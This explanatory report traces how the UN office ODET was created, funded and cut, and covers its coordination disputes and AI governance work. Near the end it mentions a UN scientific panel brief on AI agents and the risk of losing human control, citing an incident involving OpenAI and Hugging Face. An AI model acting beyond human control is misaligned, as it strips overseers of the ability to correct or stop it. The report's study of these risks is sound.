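# The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET): creation, mandate and role in AI governance

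## What is ODET, and why did UN member states ask for it?

The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) is a small office of the United Nations Secretariat. It advises the UN's leaders on technology and works with governments, companies and civil society on digital issues, including artificial intelligence (AI). It also helps the many UN bodies that work on these issues to coordinate. It has no power to regulate states or companies. ODET replaced the Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology (the Envoy's office) on 1 January 2025.

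Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, heads ODET and reports to the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres. Gill ran the Envoy's office before it became ODET. UN ODET's *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* lists his current title as Under-Secretary-General and Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Under-Secretary-General is among the highest ranks in the Secretariat. ODET's website lists the office's locations as New York, Geneva and Valencia.

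The Secretariat is the permanent staff that works under the Secretary-General. The General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, sets its budget and many of its tasks. Assembly resolutions on subjects such as AI do not bind governments, but the Assembly's budget decisions determine what the Secretariat can afford to do. Specialised agencies such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which works on telecommunications standards and radio frequencies, and UNESCO, the UN's organisation for education, science and culture, are outside the Secretariat. They have their own governing bodies and budgets, and the Secretary-General cannot give them orders.

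The Advisory Committee on Administrative and Budgetary Questions (ACABQ), which examines the Secretary-General's budget requests before member states decide on them, reported on the plan for ODET in the United Nations' *Revised estimates resulting from General Assembly resolution 79/1* (2024). It counted 15 specialised agencies and 12 funds and programmes, and it listed twelve bodies involved in digital cooperation, including ITU, UNESCO, the World Health Organization and the International Labour Organization. Any office that wants to coordinate this work has to rely on persuasion.

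All member states must pay into the UN's regular budget, according to a fixed scale. The UN also receives extrabudgetary funding, which is voluntary, so governments, foundations and other donors can stop giving it. The Envoy's office relied on voluntary funding, which is part of the reason its future was undecided in 2024.

### The Envoy on Technology

ODET's history begins in September 2018, when Guterres issued an internal strategy, the *UN Secretary-General's Strategy on New Technologies* (2018). He wrote that he "may consider appointing a Technology Envoy" once a panel of outside leaders had finished its work. He also insisted that dealing with new technologies was part of the UN's existing mandates, not a new one. Six years later, officials told the ACABQ that the strategy had indicated his intention to appoint an envoy, but his wording in 2018 was more tentative.

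Guterres set up the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation in July 2018, by the dates in the United Nations' *Roadmap for Digital Cooperation*. Gill served as its executive director and co-lead. In its June 2019 report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*, as quoted by UN ODET, the panel said that an envoy could spot "over-the-horizon concerns", provide light coordination among governments, companies and others, coordinate the technology work of UN entities, advise the Secretary-General, and work with states and businesses "to support compliance with agreed norms".

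Guterres took up only some of this. In his Road Map for Digital Cooperation of 11 June 2020 he announced that he would appoint an Envoy on Technology in 2021, and the United Nations Road Map gave the post three functions:

- to advise the UN's senior leadership on key trends in technology;
- to act as advocate and focal point for digital cooperation, so that governments, companies and civil society would have a "first port of call" in the UN system;
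- to facilitate policy discussion on emerging technologies among all these groups, with the UN as host.

The post's functions no longer included supporting compliance with norms or coordinating UN entities, although Guterres did promise that the UN would map its own technology work and look for places to consolidate.

The second function responded to Guterres's complaint that the existing arrangements for digital cooperation were "highly complex and diffused but not necessarily effective" and lacked a common entry point. He argued that this was hardest on developing countries, smaller businesses and marginalised groups, which have little money or expertise to spend on finding the right meeting. A small foreign ministry, unlike a large one, cannot follow ITU in Geneva, UNESCO in Paris and the General Assembly in New York at once.

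Guterres appointed Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile as the first Envoy on 22 January 2021, according to the library record of *Secretary-General Appoints Fabrizio Hochschild Drummond of Chile as Envoy on Technology* (2021). In the UN announcement, Guterres asked him to lead implementation of the Road Map. Days later, Guterres placed him on administrative leave while UN investigators examined accusations of harassment and abuse of authority (Reuters, *UN chief puts technology envoy on leave over harassment inquiry*, 2021). Guterres dismissed him after a yearlong investigation. The UN's spokesman gave no reasons and described the process as confidential (Lederer, *UN terminates tech chief after sexual harassment claims*, Associated Press).

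The Secretary-General appointed Gill on 10 June 2022, the date the UN's library gives for *Secretary-General Appoints Amandeep Singh Gill of India Envoy on Technology* (2022). Gill took over from Maria-Francesca Spatolisano, an Assistant Secretary-General who had been Acting Envoy, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *UN Secretary-General Appoints Professor Amandeep Singh Gill as his Envoy on Technology* (2022). He joined the UN's leadership team in mid-July, according to *Amandeep Singh Gill*, a profile by GESDA, a Geneva science-diplomacy foundation. Apart from Hochschild's few days, the UN had gone without a full Envoy for nearly eighteen months. Officials later told the ACABQ that in 2021 and 2022 the office had concentrated on supporting the Envoy as he led coordination of the Road Map, although there was no full Envoy for most of that period.

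In November 2021 the Envoy's office and the UN Secretariat's Department of Economic and Social Affairs completed a survey of digital initiatives across more than 40 UN entities, which submitted over 500 entries. In a May 2023 policy brief, Guterres mapped the UN's existing forums on digital subjects. He found that some overlapped and that there were gaps in their coverage of newer subjects such as data governance, and he complained of "fragmented and irregular policy discussions". The survey and the brief are the best evidence of a coordination problem, but the Envoy's office helped produce both and stood to gain from the finding.

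The Envoy's office was still very small in late 2024. The ACABQ listed eleven positions as of 30 November, two of them vacant, and three of the nine people in place were junior professional officers. Between January 2021 and November 2024 the office received about $5.27 million in voluntary contributions. The European Union ($1.79 million) and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American philanthropy ($1.5 million), gave more than three-fifths of this.

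Its political basis was also weak. Guterres had created the post on his own authority. According to his 2024 proposal to the United Nations General Assembly, the Assembly noted in resolution 75/316 that the Envoy's office existed and encouraged the Envoy to support collaboration inside the UN system, avoid duplication and improve transparency. The Assembly had not founded the office, so a later Secretary-General could have let it lapse without asking anybody.

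The office nevertheless took on AI work. In October 2023 Guterres convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body), made up of 39 experts from 33 countries serving in a personal capacity. The Envoy's office housed the body's secretariat. The experts published *Governing AI for Humanity* on 19 September 2024, and the last of its seven recommendations was a small AI office within the UN Secretariat, according to the UN's press release, *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024).

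### The Compact and its paragraph 72

Three days after that report came out, member states asked for an office and described it in their own terms. They did so in the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), an annex to the Pact for the Future, which the General Assembly adopted as resolution 79/1 on 22 September 2024 at the Summit of the Future in New York. Guterres had proposed such an agreement in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, and the Envoy coordinated the Secretariat's work on developing it. The Envoy's office therefore helped prepare the agreement that ensured it would have a successor, although states negotiated and adopted the text.

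The Compact is not legally binding. States adopted it by consensus (Schoemaker, 2026, *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*) and are due to review it in 2027. Its topics include internet access, data, human rights online and AI. In paragraph 56, states committed to establishing an international scientific panel on AI and starting a global dialogue on AI governance. The office appears in paragraph 72, among the provisions on follow-up, and that paragraph does not mention AI.

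It opens with states recognising why the office is needed: "further strengthening of system-wide coordination is required" if the UN is to serve as the inclusive platform for digital cooperation that the Compact describes. "System-wide" includes the specialised agencies as well as the Secretariat. Coordination is the only purpose that states gave for the new office, and Guterres had left it out of the Envoy's three functions in 2020.

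Member states asked the Secretary-General to consult them and then submit a proposal for the office to the General Assembly during its seventy-ninth session, which ran from September 2024 to September 2025. The request, which the UN reproduces in *Follow-up and review action 10*, left the decision to create the office with member states and gave them another chance to argue about its size and cost.

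The office was to be established by "building on and incorporating the activities and resources" of the Envoy's office. Under this wording, it would absorb the Envoy's office rather than operate alongside it. Officials told the ACABQ that states negotiating the Compact had understood the phrase to imply that the three existing functions would continue. If that is right, paragraph 72 added coordination and gave the Envoy's earlier work a basis in an Assembly decision for the first time.

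The office's new task is to "facilitate" while "working closely with existing mechanisms", of which there were already many. The heads of the UN's agencies, funds and programmes have met in a joint board, now the Chief Executives Board for Coordination, since 1946. The UN Group on the Information Society, with 39 agencies, dates from 2006, and a task team on science and technology for development, with 47 entities, dates from 2015. ITU and UNESCO have provided the secretariat for an inter-agency working group on AI since 2020. Officials assured the ACABQ that the Compact did not aim to centralise digital cooperation and that the office would practise "horizontal facilitation and not hierarchical oversight".

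Officials justified adding an office to so many committees by saying that no existing entity had a mandate broad enough to coordinate across all the sectors or to represent the UN on the Compact. They added that small delegations would keep their first point of contact and that agencies would gain an "honest broker". The ACABQ was only partly persuaded and wanted a full map of the existing mechanisms and the gaps between them, to avoid duplication. Outside the UN, *Digital governance needs the IGF*, published by Tech Policy Press, argued that digital governance needed the Internet Governance Forum more than it needed a new office. The forum is a UN-convened meeting open to governments, companies, engineers and civil society. The officials' point about mandates seems sound, since each of the older groups has a narrower or more general subject. But a gap in mandates does not prove that a new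 office can fill it, especially one with no authority over the agencies.

Paragraph 72 required the proposal to include "detailed information on operational functions, structure, location, mandate renewal, resources and staffing", and states could later object on any of these points. An early draft of the Compact recommended that the Assembly establish a dedicated office in the Secretariat, with a liaison presence in Geneva, according to the summary in *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available* from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. The adopted paragraph mentions neither the Secretariat nor Geneva, and it leaves location and mandate renewal to be settled. It seems some states wanted less about the office fixed in advance, but the two texts alone are not enough to identify them.

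Guterres proposed basing the office in New York, with a presence in Geneva, where many of the agencies are. In his proposal to the United Nations General Assembly, he described work on emerging technologies as a continuing function that would evolve with the Assembly's decisions, and he suggested no end date for the office's mandate. The Assembly approved the office on 24 December 2024 as part of the UN budget for 2025, which it adopted without a vote, according to IISD, a sustainable-development research institute.

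### What states wanted, and what counts as "emerging"

Between the Compact and the budget request, the Secretariat consulted member states, as paragraph 72 required. The public account of what states wanted comes from officials while they were defending their own proposal to the ACABQ, and they did not attribute positions to particular countries. According to them, states wanted a mandate that would stay useful in a fast-changing field and a name flexible enough to cover new developments. States also asked for explicit references to "emerging technologies", system-wide coordination, and capacity-building in the Global South in technologies such as AI. Delegations broadly supported offices in both New York and Geneva, and some stressed that a presence in the Global South would matter to developing countries.

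The request about capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire skills, equipment and institutions, received a limited response. Guterres described the office as too small to do this work by itself. It would develop resources, spread good practice and arrange partnerships to support the UN entities already doing the work.

The office's name includes "emerging technologies", but the UN has no single definition of the term. Officials told the ACABQ in general terms that such technologies are novel and uncertain, that their applications are still evolving, and that much of their potential is unrealised. They also pointed to earlier documents, which differ in what they cover. The 2018 strategy refers to AI, robotics, materials science, social networking and biotechnology. The 2020 Road Map covers a range of technologies in connection with internet access, the digital economy and development.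 UN ODET now gives AI and quantum technologies as examples.

This vagueness suited states that did not want to reopen the mandate whenever a new technology appeared, but it means the name alone does not show where the office's subject ends. Biotechnology fits the officials' description about as well as AI does, and the World Health Organization, for one, already works on parts of it. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* limits its commitments to the "non-military domain", so the task of supporting the Compact does not extend to autonomous weapons or other military uses of AI.

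## What did the General Assembly approve, and what has the office had to work with?

The General Assembly approved six posts and $1,543,000 for ODET's first year. Guterres had asked for sixteen posts and $2,691,700, so the approved budget was about 43% smaller than his request. The six posts already existed in the Envoy's office, where donors had paid for them until then.

Guterres had until September 2025 to make a proposal under paragraph 72 of the Compact, but the United Nations library dates his request to 8 November 2024, and the Assembly voted on 24 December. Officials justified the speed to the ACABQ by citing the Compact's deadlines, including one in 2025 for a report on ways to fund AI capacity-building.

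### The request and the ACABQ's objections

Guterres set out his plan in the United Nations report *Estimaciones revisadas resultantes de la resolución 79/1 de la Asamblea General* (2024). He wanted to move six posts from voluntary funding to the regular budget: Gill's, four professional posts and an administrative assistant. He also wanted ten new posts, including a director (grade D-2) who would have ranked directly below Gill.

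The sixteen people would have worked in three teams. Gill's office in New York would have had six posts. A three-person UN System Coordination Unit would have worked with the agencies in Geneva. The largest team, a seven-person Policy, Research and Support Section, would have organised discussions with governments and companies, studied the effects of new technologies and tracked how states carried out the Compact. One of its members would also have worked in Geneva.

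Salaries and related staff costs made up $2,302,900 of the request for 2025. The largest items in the remaining $388,800 were travel ($139,000) and consultants ($110,600). The request was lower than the cost of a fully staffed office because UN budget practice assumes a 50% vacancy rate for new posts in their first year, so it covered only about half the cost of the ten additions. Guterres expected to need $3,436,900 a year from 2026, and the $1,543,000 the Assembly approved was less than half of that.

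The ACABQ issued its report on 16 December. It supported the six conversions, opposed all ten new posts "at this stage" and recommended "a phased approach". The office would open with the six posts, and the Secretary-General would then reassess its staffing, structure and regional presence in the next budget. In its report to the United Nations General Assembly, the committee gave three reasons:

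- The policy section was growing considerably, and the Secretariat had not explained well enough what the extra staff would do, including how they would support member states.
- The Secretariat still had to define the office's coordinating role, with a full map of the existing UN mechanisms.
- The office needed a presence within the UN's regional economic commissions, where Guterres had proposed no posts.

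The committee also recommended cutting 10% from the budgets for consultants and travel. It encouraged the office to use its own staff and hold more meetings online.

The first objection was reasonable, since half of the ten new posts were in the policy section. The second is harder to reconcile with the ACABQ's cuts, because the committee wanted the coordinating role worked out in detail but its cuts reduced the coordination unit from three people to one, the team leader in Geneva. States had given coordination as the office's purpose in paragraph 72. One mid-level official could hardly map the work of dozens of UN entities and also bring them together regularly.

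The ACABQ was similarly cautious about other requests in the same report. It recommended a phased approach to conflict prevention and supported only seven of the 22 new posts that Guterres wanted for the Department of Political and Peacebuilding Affairs. It often gave the same reason, that existing staff could absorb the work. ODET, however, received none of its new posts.

### One section of a budget resolution

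The request then went to the General Assembly's Fifth Committee, where all member states negotiate the UN budget. Delegates took it up in what was meant to be the last week of their session. According to the UN's meeting summary, *Fifth Committee Delegates Support Proposed Funding to Implement Pact for Future*, the United Kingdom was disappointed that the ACABQ had recommended such large cuts. The United States supported the Pact and its annexes and opposed postponing the matter, but it deeply regretted that the Secretariat had introduced the report too late for the committee to examine it properly.

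Because of the delay, delegates also agreed, as an exception, to start work with the ACABQ's report available only in English. The European Union's representative objected that delays in the Secretariat had once again damaged multilingualism.

No delegation in that summary opposed the office. But the committee's chair drew up the final text after informal consultations, so the public meeting shows little of how states negotiated it. The draft, the United Nations' *Special subjects relating to the proposed programme budget for 2025* (2024), was a 25-page resolution that also dealt with a war crimes court for Sierra Leone and office buildings in Nairobi. It covers ODET in section X, on the costs of the Pact for the Future.

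According to the UN library record, the Fifth Committee approved the draft without a vote, and the Assembly did the same at its 55th plenary meeting on 24 December. The resolution is listed as 79/258 A in the record but numbered 79/258 in the printed text. The UN web page that tracks the Compact gives the approval date as 31 December, but that is when the UN issued the document.

Section X establishes the office under the budget heading "Overall policymaking, direction and coordination" and converts the six posts, each in a single sentence. It does not list the office's functions or set an end date. Guterres had listed functions in his report, but the Assembly only "takes note" of that report, which in UN usage means neither approval nor disapproval. The Assembly "endorses" the ACABQ's conclusions and recommendations, so the committee's phased approach has firmer backing than Guterres's description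 of the office.

This legal form also makes the office easy to change, because ODET has no founding statute that states would have to reopen. The Assembly reviews the office's posts and funding every year in the UN budget, and could enlarge or shrink it with a few lines in a later budget resolution.

### How much of the money was for ODET?

Section X contains several sums, and some accounts quote only one of them. According to the UN press release *Fifth Committee Approves $3.72 Billion Budget for 2025*, member states approved $2.9 million after Guterres had requested $8.5 million. IISD repeated the comparison, but only the $8.5 million included money for the Compact. ODET's money is in the draft resolution's separate paragraph on the Compact.

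| | Requested for 2025 | Approved for 2025 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODET | $2,691,700 | $1,543,000 | 43% |
| The Compact as a whole, including ODET | $3,290,400 | $1,719,900 | 48% |
| The rest of the Pact | $5,183,600 | $2,920,500 | 44% |
| Total | $8,474,000 | $4,640,400 | 45% |

The other $176,900 for the Compact went to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, for a working group on data governance. When the same items are compared, states approved a little over half of what Guterres had requested for the Pact and its annexes, not the third that the press release implies. They cut the request for ODET by about the same proportion as the rest.

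### The same staff, with safer funding

The UN said in a press release, *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025), that ODET had "a strengthened mandate", but the Assembly added no staff. It moved the existing core staff onto the regular budget. In late 2024, the Envoy's office had six filled positions, not counting junior professional officers, whose own governments usually pay for them. The six converted posts have the same grades as those positions.

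The Assembly approved slightly more for 2025 than the roughly $1.4 million a year that the Envoy's office had raised in voluntary contributions since 2021. Unlike those contributions, the new money does not depend on donors renewing their gifts.

Besides the European Union and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, by far the largest donors, the ACABQ's list for January 2021 to November 2024 includes:

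| Donor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Digital cooperation fund, managed through the UN Development Programme | $583,938 |
| Japan | $321,197 |
| UNICEF | $274,268 |
| Switzerland | $200,000 |
| United Kingdom | $194,693 |
| Gates Foundation | $93,458 |
| International Organisation of La Francophonie, a body of French-speaking states | $39,752 |

All the contributions on the list add up to $5,001,781, which is $270,001 less than the printed total. A missing donor or a misprint could explain the difference. The lower figure gives an average of about $1.3 million a year, so the comparison with 2025 barely changes.

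ODET can still accept voluntary contributions. Officials told the ACABQ that they would ask each government donor whether to end or continue its agreement, and that their request did not assume that any would continue. They also planned a fundraising strategy for the new office. The six posts include only regular-budget jobs, so more people may work for ODET. The ACABQ's list stops before ODET opened, so it does not show who has given money since.

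Guterres had planned twelve posts in New York and four in Geneva, but the ACABQ's recommended cuts left one in Geneva. ODET's website now lists a third location, Valencia, which was not in his plan. None of the three cities is in the Global South, where some delegations had wanted a presence.

### The 2026 budget and the UN80 cuts

The ACABQ had left the office's growth to the next budget. In May 2025, in the United Nations' *Proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025), Guterres named ODET among the offices due for an increase. He proposed an extra $341,000 for work arising from the Pact and removed $65,700 for short-term projects that were ending. The net increase of about 17% would have paid for three more posts, compared with the ten he had sought six months earlier.

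By then the UN was already planning cuts. In March 2025 Guterres had launched UN80, a reform programme meant to make the organisation cheaper and more efficient as its income shrank. In September he proposed lower budgets for every part of the Secretariat, set out in the United Nations' *Revised estimates relating to the proposed programme budget for 2026* (2025).

| Stage | Regular-budget posts | Regular-budget money |
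|---|---|---|
| Request for 2025 (November 2024) | 16 | $2,691,700 |
| Approved for 2025 (December 2024) | 6 | $1,543,000 |
| Approved for 2025, as later restated | 6 | $1,623,200 |
| First proposal for 2026 (May 2025) | 9 | $1,898,500 |
| Revised proposal for 2026 (September 2025) | 8 | $1,611,800 |

The restated figure for 2025 is $80,200 higher than the one in the resolution. The most likely cause is recosting, the UN's routine adjustment of budgets for inflation and exchange rates. The sums for travel, consultants, temporary staff and hospitality all rose by about 6%, which looks more like a price adjustment than a decision to expand the office.

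The UN80 cuts reduced the first proposal for ODET's 2026 budget by $286,700, or 15.1%. Guterres also proposed cutting the Secretariat's overall regular budget by 15.1%, but he measured that cut against the approved budget for 2025. Compared with its own approved 2025 budget, ODET's funding would fall by only 0.7%, and its posts would rise from six to eight, while the Secretariat would lose almost a fifth of its posts. Guterres said he had concentrated the reductions on the larger departments.

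ODET also did better than another office connected with the Pact. Guterres requested regular-budget money for a Special Envoy for Future Generations, with a staff of five, but withdrew the request after the ACABQ declined to support the envoy's own post.

UN80 would nevertheless change how ODET works. Guterres proposed abolishing its only administrative assistant post, one of the original six, and sharing that work among the remaining staff. One of the new posts would be more junior than he had first planned. The office would have no money for consultants, and its travel budget would fall from $133,100 to $38,100. Posts would take up about 93% of the budget, up from 80% in 2025. Guterres expected fewer substantive meetings and said the office would try to hold them online, which is a real drawback for an office that relies on persuasion.

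The Assembly adopted the 2026 budget without a vote on 30 December 2025. According to IISD, the budget "largely reflects" the 15% cut that Guterres had proposed, although the total of $3.45 billion was only about 7% below the 2025 budget. IISD gives no breakdown by office, so ODET's eight posts and $1,611,800 are a guide to its size in 2026 rather than a confirmed allocation.

An office may not be able to spend all of its approved budget. Many states pay their contributions late, and the United Nations began 2025 with a cash deficit of $135 million and $760 million in unpaid contributions from earlier years. The Secretariat restricted spending and hiring from the start of the year, and by early March it aimed to hold back about $600 million, or 17% of the budget. For ODET, 17% would have been about $276,000, roughly the increase Guterres proposed for 2026, though the Secretariat may not have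 spread the restrictions evenly. IISD cites the UN's budget chief as saying that unpaid contributions had reached $1.586 billion by 1 December 2025.

States usually settle the next year's budget in the last days of December, so ODET's allocation for 2027 was probably still undecided in early December 2026. Pressure to save money continued. When states adopted the 2026 budget, the United States said it expected further reform proposals in the budgets for 2027 and 2028, including structural changes and an end to duplication.

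## What is ODET supposed to do, and what has it done?

ODET has five functions, according to the ACABQ's report on the plan for the office. It inherited three from the Envoy's office: advising the UN's leaders on technology, acting as focal point for digital cooperation and hosting policy discussions. The other two were new in 2024: strengthening coordination on digital and emerging technologies within and across the UN system, and supporting the follow-up and implementation of the Compact. ODET now describes the same five functions in more detail, listing policy research under its advisory work, help for the Internet Governance Forum under policy discussions, and implementation maps and the tracking of endorsements under its work on the Compact.

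None of this lets ODET make decisions for anyone else, which is what officials meant by "horizontal facilitation". Suppose ITU and UNESCO each planned a course on AI for civil servants. ODET could list both courses, bring the two agencies together, suggest a joint course and tell the Secretary-General about the overlap, but it could not cancel either course or move its budget. ODET has even less power over governments and companies. It can invite them to meetings and publish information they volunteer, but it cannot inspect an AI system, demand information or fine anyone.

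ODET does have some influence over money, because Gill chairs the steering committee of the Digital Cooperation Fund, a pool of voluntary contributions for joint UN projects. Donors had committed $8.6 million by March 2026, according to the fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026). Five UN bodies take part, including ODET and the UN Development Programme (UNDP). The fund gives bodies that want a share a reason to plan together, but $8.6 million is small for more than two years of fundraising, and ITU and UNESCO are not among the five.

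### The duplication dispute

The ACABQ had asked for a full map of the UN's coordination groups so that ODET would not repeat their work. The two that matter most to what followed are the UN Group on the Information Society (UNGIS) and the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. UNGIS coordinates work on the goals of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a UN summit on internet access and digital development held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005. The working group is meant to combine the UN's ethical and technical work on AI.

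The UN does not appear to have published that map, although it has published partial ones. In paragraph 71 of the Compact, states asked for an implementation map of what UN bodies and others were contributing. In *Global Digital Compact (GDC) Implementation Map* (2025), ITU introduced it that November to a panel of the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, the UN body that reviews progress on WSIS. The detailed version on UNCTAD's website is organized by commitment. For the promise to connect all schools and hospitals to the internet, for example, it lists Giga, a joint project of ITU and UNICEF, and several WSIS bodies. The map shows who is working on a subject, but not which group should coordinate them, which was the ACABQ's question.

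The Working Group on Digital Technologies, which ODET and ITU co-chair, produced the implementation map. Officials did not include this group in the list of coordination groups they gave the ACABQ in 2024, so it is probably newer than the list. If so, the UN added another coordination group after a complaint that there were too many. Co-chairing the group does at least link ODET to ITU, which runs the UNGIS secretariat.

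States returned to the question in December 2025, when they reviewed WSIS after twenty years. The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), resolution 80/173, divides the work as follows:

| Task | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Policy coherence and programme coordination on digital matters across the UN system | UNGIS, with ITU as its secretariat |
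| A joint road map for WSIS and the Compact | UNGIS |
| Road maps for each WSIS topic, linked to the Compact's commitments | The agencies that lead on each topic, in coordination with UNGIS |
| A map of the UN's AI capacity-building work, and action on the gaps | Inter-Agency Working Group on AI |
| The secretariat of the Internet Governance Forum, now a permanent forum | Department of Economic and Social Affairs |
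| Facilitating system-wide coordination, and supporting follow-up to the Compact | ODET |

ODET kept the task it had in the Compact, but the Assembly only "notes" that the office exists. The Assembly also calls for UNGIS to continue and grow stronger, and describes it as the UN system's "inter-agency mechanism" for coordination "on digital matters", without limiting this to WSIS. On paper, UNGIS now has the broad mandate that officials said no existing body had when they justified ODET a year earlier.

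This followed a months-long campaign. The UN's Economic and Social Council recommended strengthening UNGIS, adding more UN offices to it and bringing the Compact's commitments into the WSIS system (CADE, *ECOSOC adopts CSTD draft resolution on WSIS outcomes implementation*). In a statement during the negotiations, UNGIS (2025) welcomed a draft that called it the UN's "inter-agency stewardship mechanism". The adopted text does not include the word "stewardship", so states agreed to slightly less than UNGIS had welcomed. ODET is a member of UNGIS, and its entry on the group's website (ITU, *ODET*) describes its mandate as enhanced.

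ITU, UNESCO and the UN's economic commission for Western Asia led the small group that began work on the joint road map, according to a meeting summary from UNGIS (2026). Governments discussed the result in Geneva on 21 April 2026, and automatic transcripts published by UNGIS (2026) show that the dispute continued. Italy, speaking for the European Union, wanted the Compact "firmly anchored in the existing WSIS architecture", without a proliferation of new entities. Switzerland asked for more streamlined cooperation between UNGIS and the Working Group on Digital Technologies. Portugal objected that the draft gave some parts of the WSIS system a more central role than states had agreed in December.

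ODET's representative fully supported joining forces and asked for additions to the draft, including the Global Dialogue due in New York in 2027. The draft listed only the Geneva one. The exchange suggests that ODET is one coordinator among several and has to argue for inclusion in documents that other bodies write.

### The record on the Compact

Companies, civil society groups and others can endorse the Compact on a UN website. ODET lists tracking these endorsements as one of its tasks, but gives no total in its description of the task. Endorsements show support for the Compact but don't show whether anyone has acted on it.

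The United Nations also tracks individual commitments online. Its page on paragraph 72 lists ODET as the lead entity and has one milestone, the Assembly's approval of the office, which is marked complete. The page has no measure of whether coordination has improved.

A project that ODET manages in Geneva helped launch the UN Digital Cooperation Portal in 2025. More than 15 UN entities use the portal to present their progress on the Compact's five objectives, and it also collects public information on what others are doing. The UN's 2021 survey of digital work covered more than 40 entities, so the portal probably leaves out many of them. The project depends on voluntary funding from the Digital Cooperation Fund. According to the Fund, the UN's engagement in Geneva would have been more limited without this support.

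ODET also organises a Digital Cooperation Day in New York each September, during the week world leaders attend the General Assembly. At the first, in 2025, more than 200 people attended an event on digital public infrastructure, or shared systems such as digital identity and payments. ODET and UNDP released the second version of a set of safeguards for these systems at the event, with over 250 good practices meant to prevent exclusion, surveillance and other harms.

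The safeguards have come closer to having an effect outside the UN than most of ODET's work. According to the Fund, nine countries are implementing them and 16 more have asked for support. In the same report, the Fund also writes of 25 governments "now building against the Framework", which counts the 16 requests as adoption. For the nine countries, the Fund reports what governments are doing, but not whether people are safer as a result.

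The second Digital Cooperation Day, on 21 September 2026, focused on AI. In the programme, UN ODET's *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*, the office announced the launch of its AI Strategy Blueprint, an online platform and method for taking a government from an initial mandate to a national AI strategy with a budget. Lesotho is the first country to use it, starting with how to get computing power when energy and water are scarce. The Blueprint gives ODET a more direct role in capacity-building than Guterres described in 2024, when he considered the office too small to do such work by itself. It is too early to know whether Lesotho will adopt a strategy or be able to pay for one.

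ODET's other activities were mostly events and partnerships. In June 2025 ODET and the Secretariat's information technology office hosted UN Open Source Week, which drew over 1,000 participants from 75 countries. ODET also started a network of mayors with UN-Habitat, the UN's programme for cities. Attendance at such events is good evidence that ODET can convene people, but little evidence of what they did afterwards.

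### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

ODET's most prominent work has been on AI. In the Compact, member states committed to a Scientific Panel and a Global Dialogue, and on 26 August 2025 they agreed how both would operate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), resolution 79/325, establishes a panel of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They must produce one report a year that assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts without prescribing policy. Governments and others discuss the report at the Global Dialogue, which lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. The panel and the Dialogue both exclude military AI.

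The Digital Cooperation Fund says its AI project "contributed to" the adoption of this resolution. After the Advisory Body finished its work in 2024, the project kept scientists and policymakers in contact while states negotiated. This may have helped, but the states wrote and adopted the text, and the Fund offers no evidence that they would have failed without the project.

The resolution does not mention ODET. In paragraph 10, the Assembly asks the Secretary-General to arrange "appropriate Secretariat support" for the Panel and the Dialogue, within existing resources and mandates. It tells him to use capacities from across the UN system and names only the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which ITU and UNESCO lead. ODET's role therefore comes from how the UN carried out this request, and a later Secretary-General could arrange the support differently without a new resolution.

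Gill and ODET coordinate the Panel's secretariat, which includes members from ITU and UNESCO. The UN's *FAQ* on the Panel describes their role as "enabling": they handle logistics and administration, and give other substantive support when the Panel requests it. They do not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. ITU, UNESCO, ODET and the Secretary-General's executive office form the Dialogue's joint secretariat. According to the UN's *FAQ* on the Dialogue, ITU and UNESCO coordinated the first Dialogue in 2026.

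More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the Panel in an open call that closed on 31 October 2025. Guterres recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The Panel published its Preliminary Report on 1 July, less than five months after the appointments. It warned that current safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The Panel has since issued its first thematic brief, on AI agents and the risk of losing human control. The brief examines an incident involving the AI companies OpenAI and Hugging Face, which UN ODET's *Global Cooperation on AI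 Governance* presents as one of the clearest real warnings so far of how such a loss could happen. ODET can take some credit for helping a new body work quickly, but the 40 experts are responsible for the warnings.

The first annual Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. Organisations and individuals had sent 1,532 written submissions beforehand. ITU reported that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This difference helps explain why so much of ODET's AI work concerns skills, finance and national strategies.

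States did not negotiate an agreement at the Dialogue. The UN had designed it that way so that every country could take part on an equal footing. The co-chairs published a summary of their own observations, in which they saw some convergence on the need to close gaps in computing power and skills, to protect human rights and especially children, and to cooperate through the UN. An online hub displayed more than 350 commitments, announcements and initiatives from governments and others. These entries show wide interest, but not that any government or company changed its conduct because of the Dialogue.

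ODET's contribution is hard to separate from its partners'. Gill spoke at the opening, after the heads of ITU and UNESCO. ODET, ITU, UNESCO and the Digital Cooperation Fund ran a call for people from developing countries who needed help to attend. Four outside organisations, including two German political foundations, provided money or other support.

### AI capacity-building

In July 2025 Guterres issued the report on voluntary funding for AI capacity-building that officials had cited to explain their hurry to set up ODET. A second report, on the difficulties developing countries face, followed in September 2026. ODET presents both as part of its work and publishes background papers with them, including overviews of what UN bodies already do to build AI capacity. In December 2025 the Assembly asked the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI to map much the same activities. ODET and the working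 group may have shared information, but this is the kind of overlap the ACABQ had in mind.

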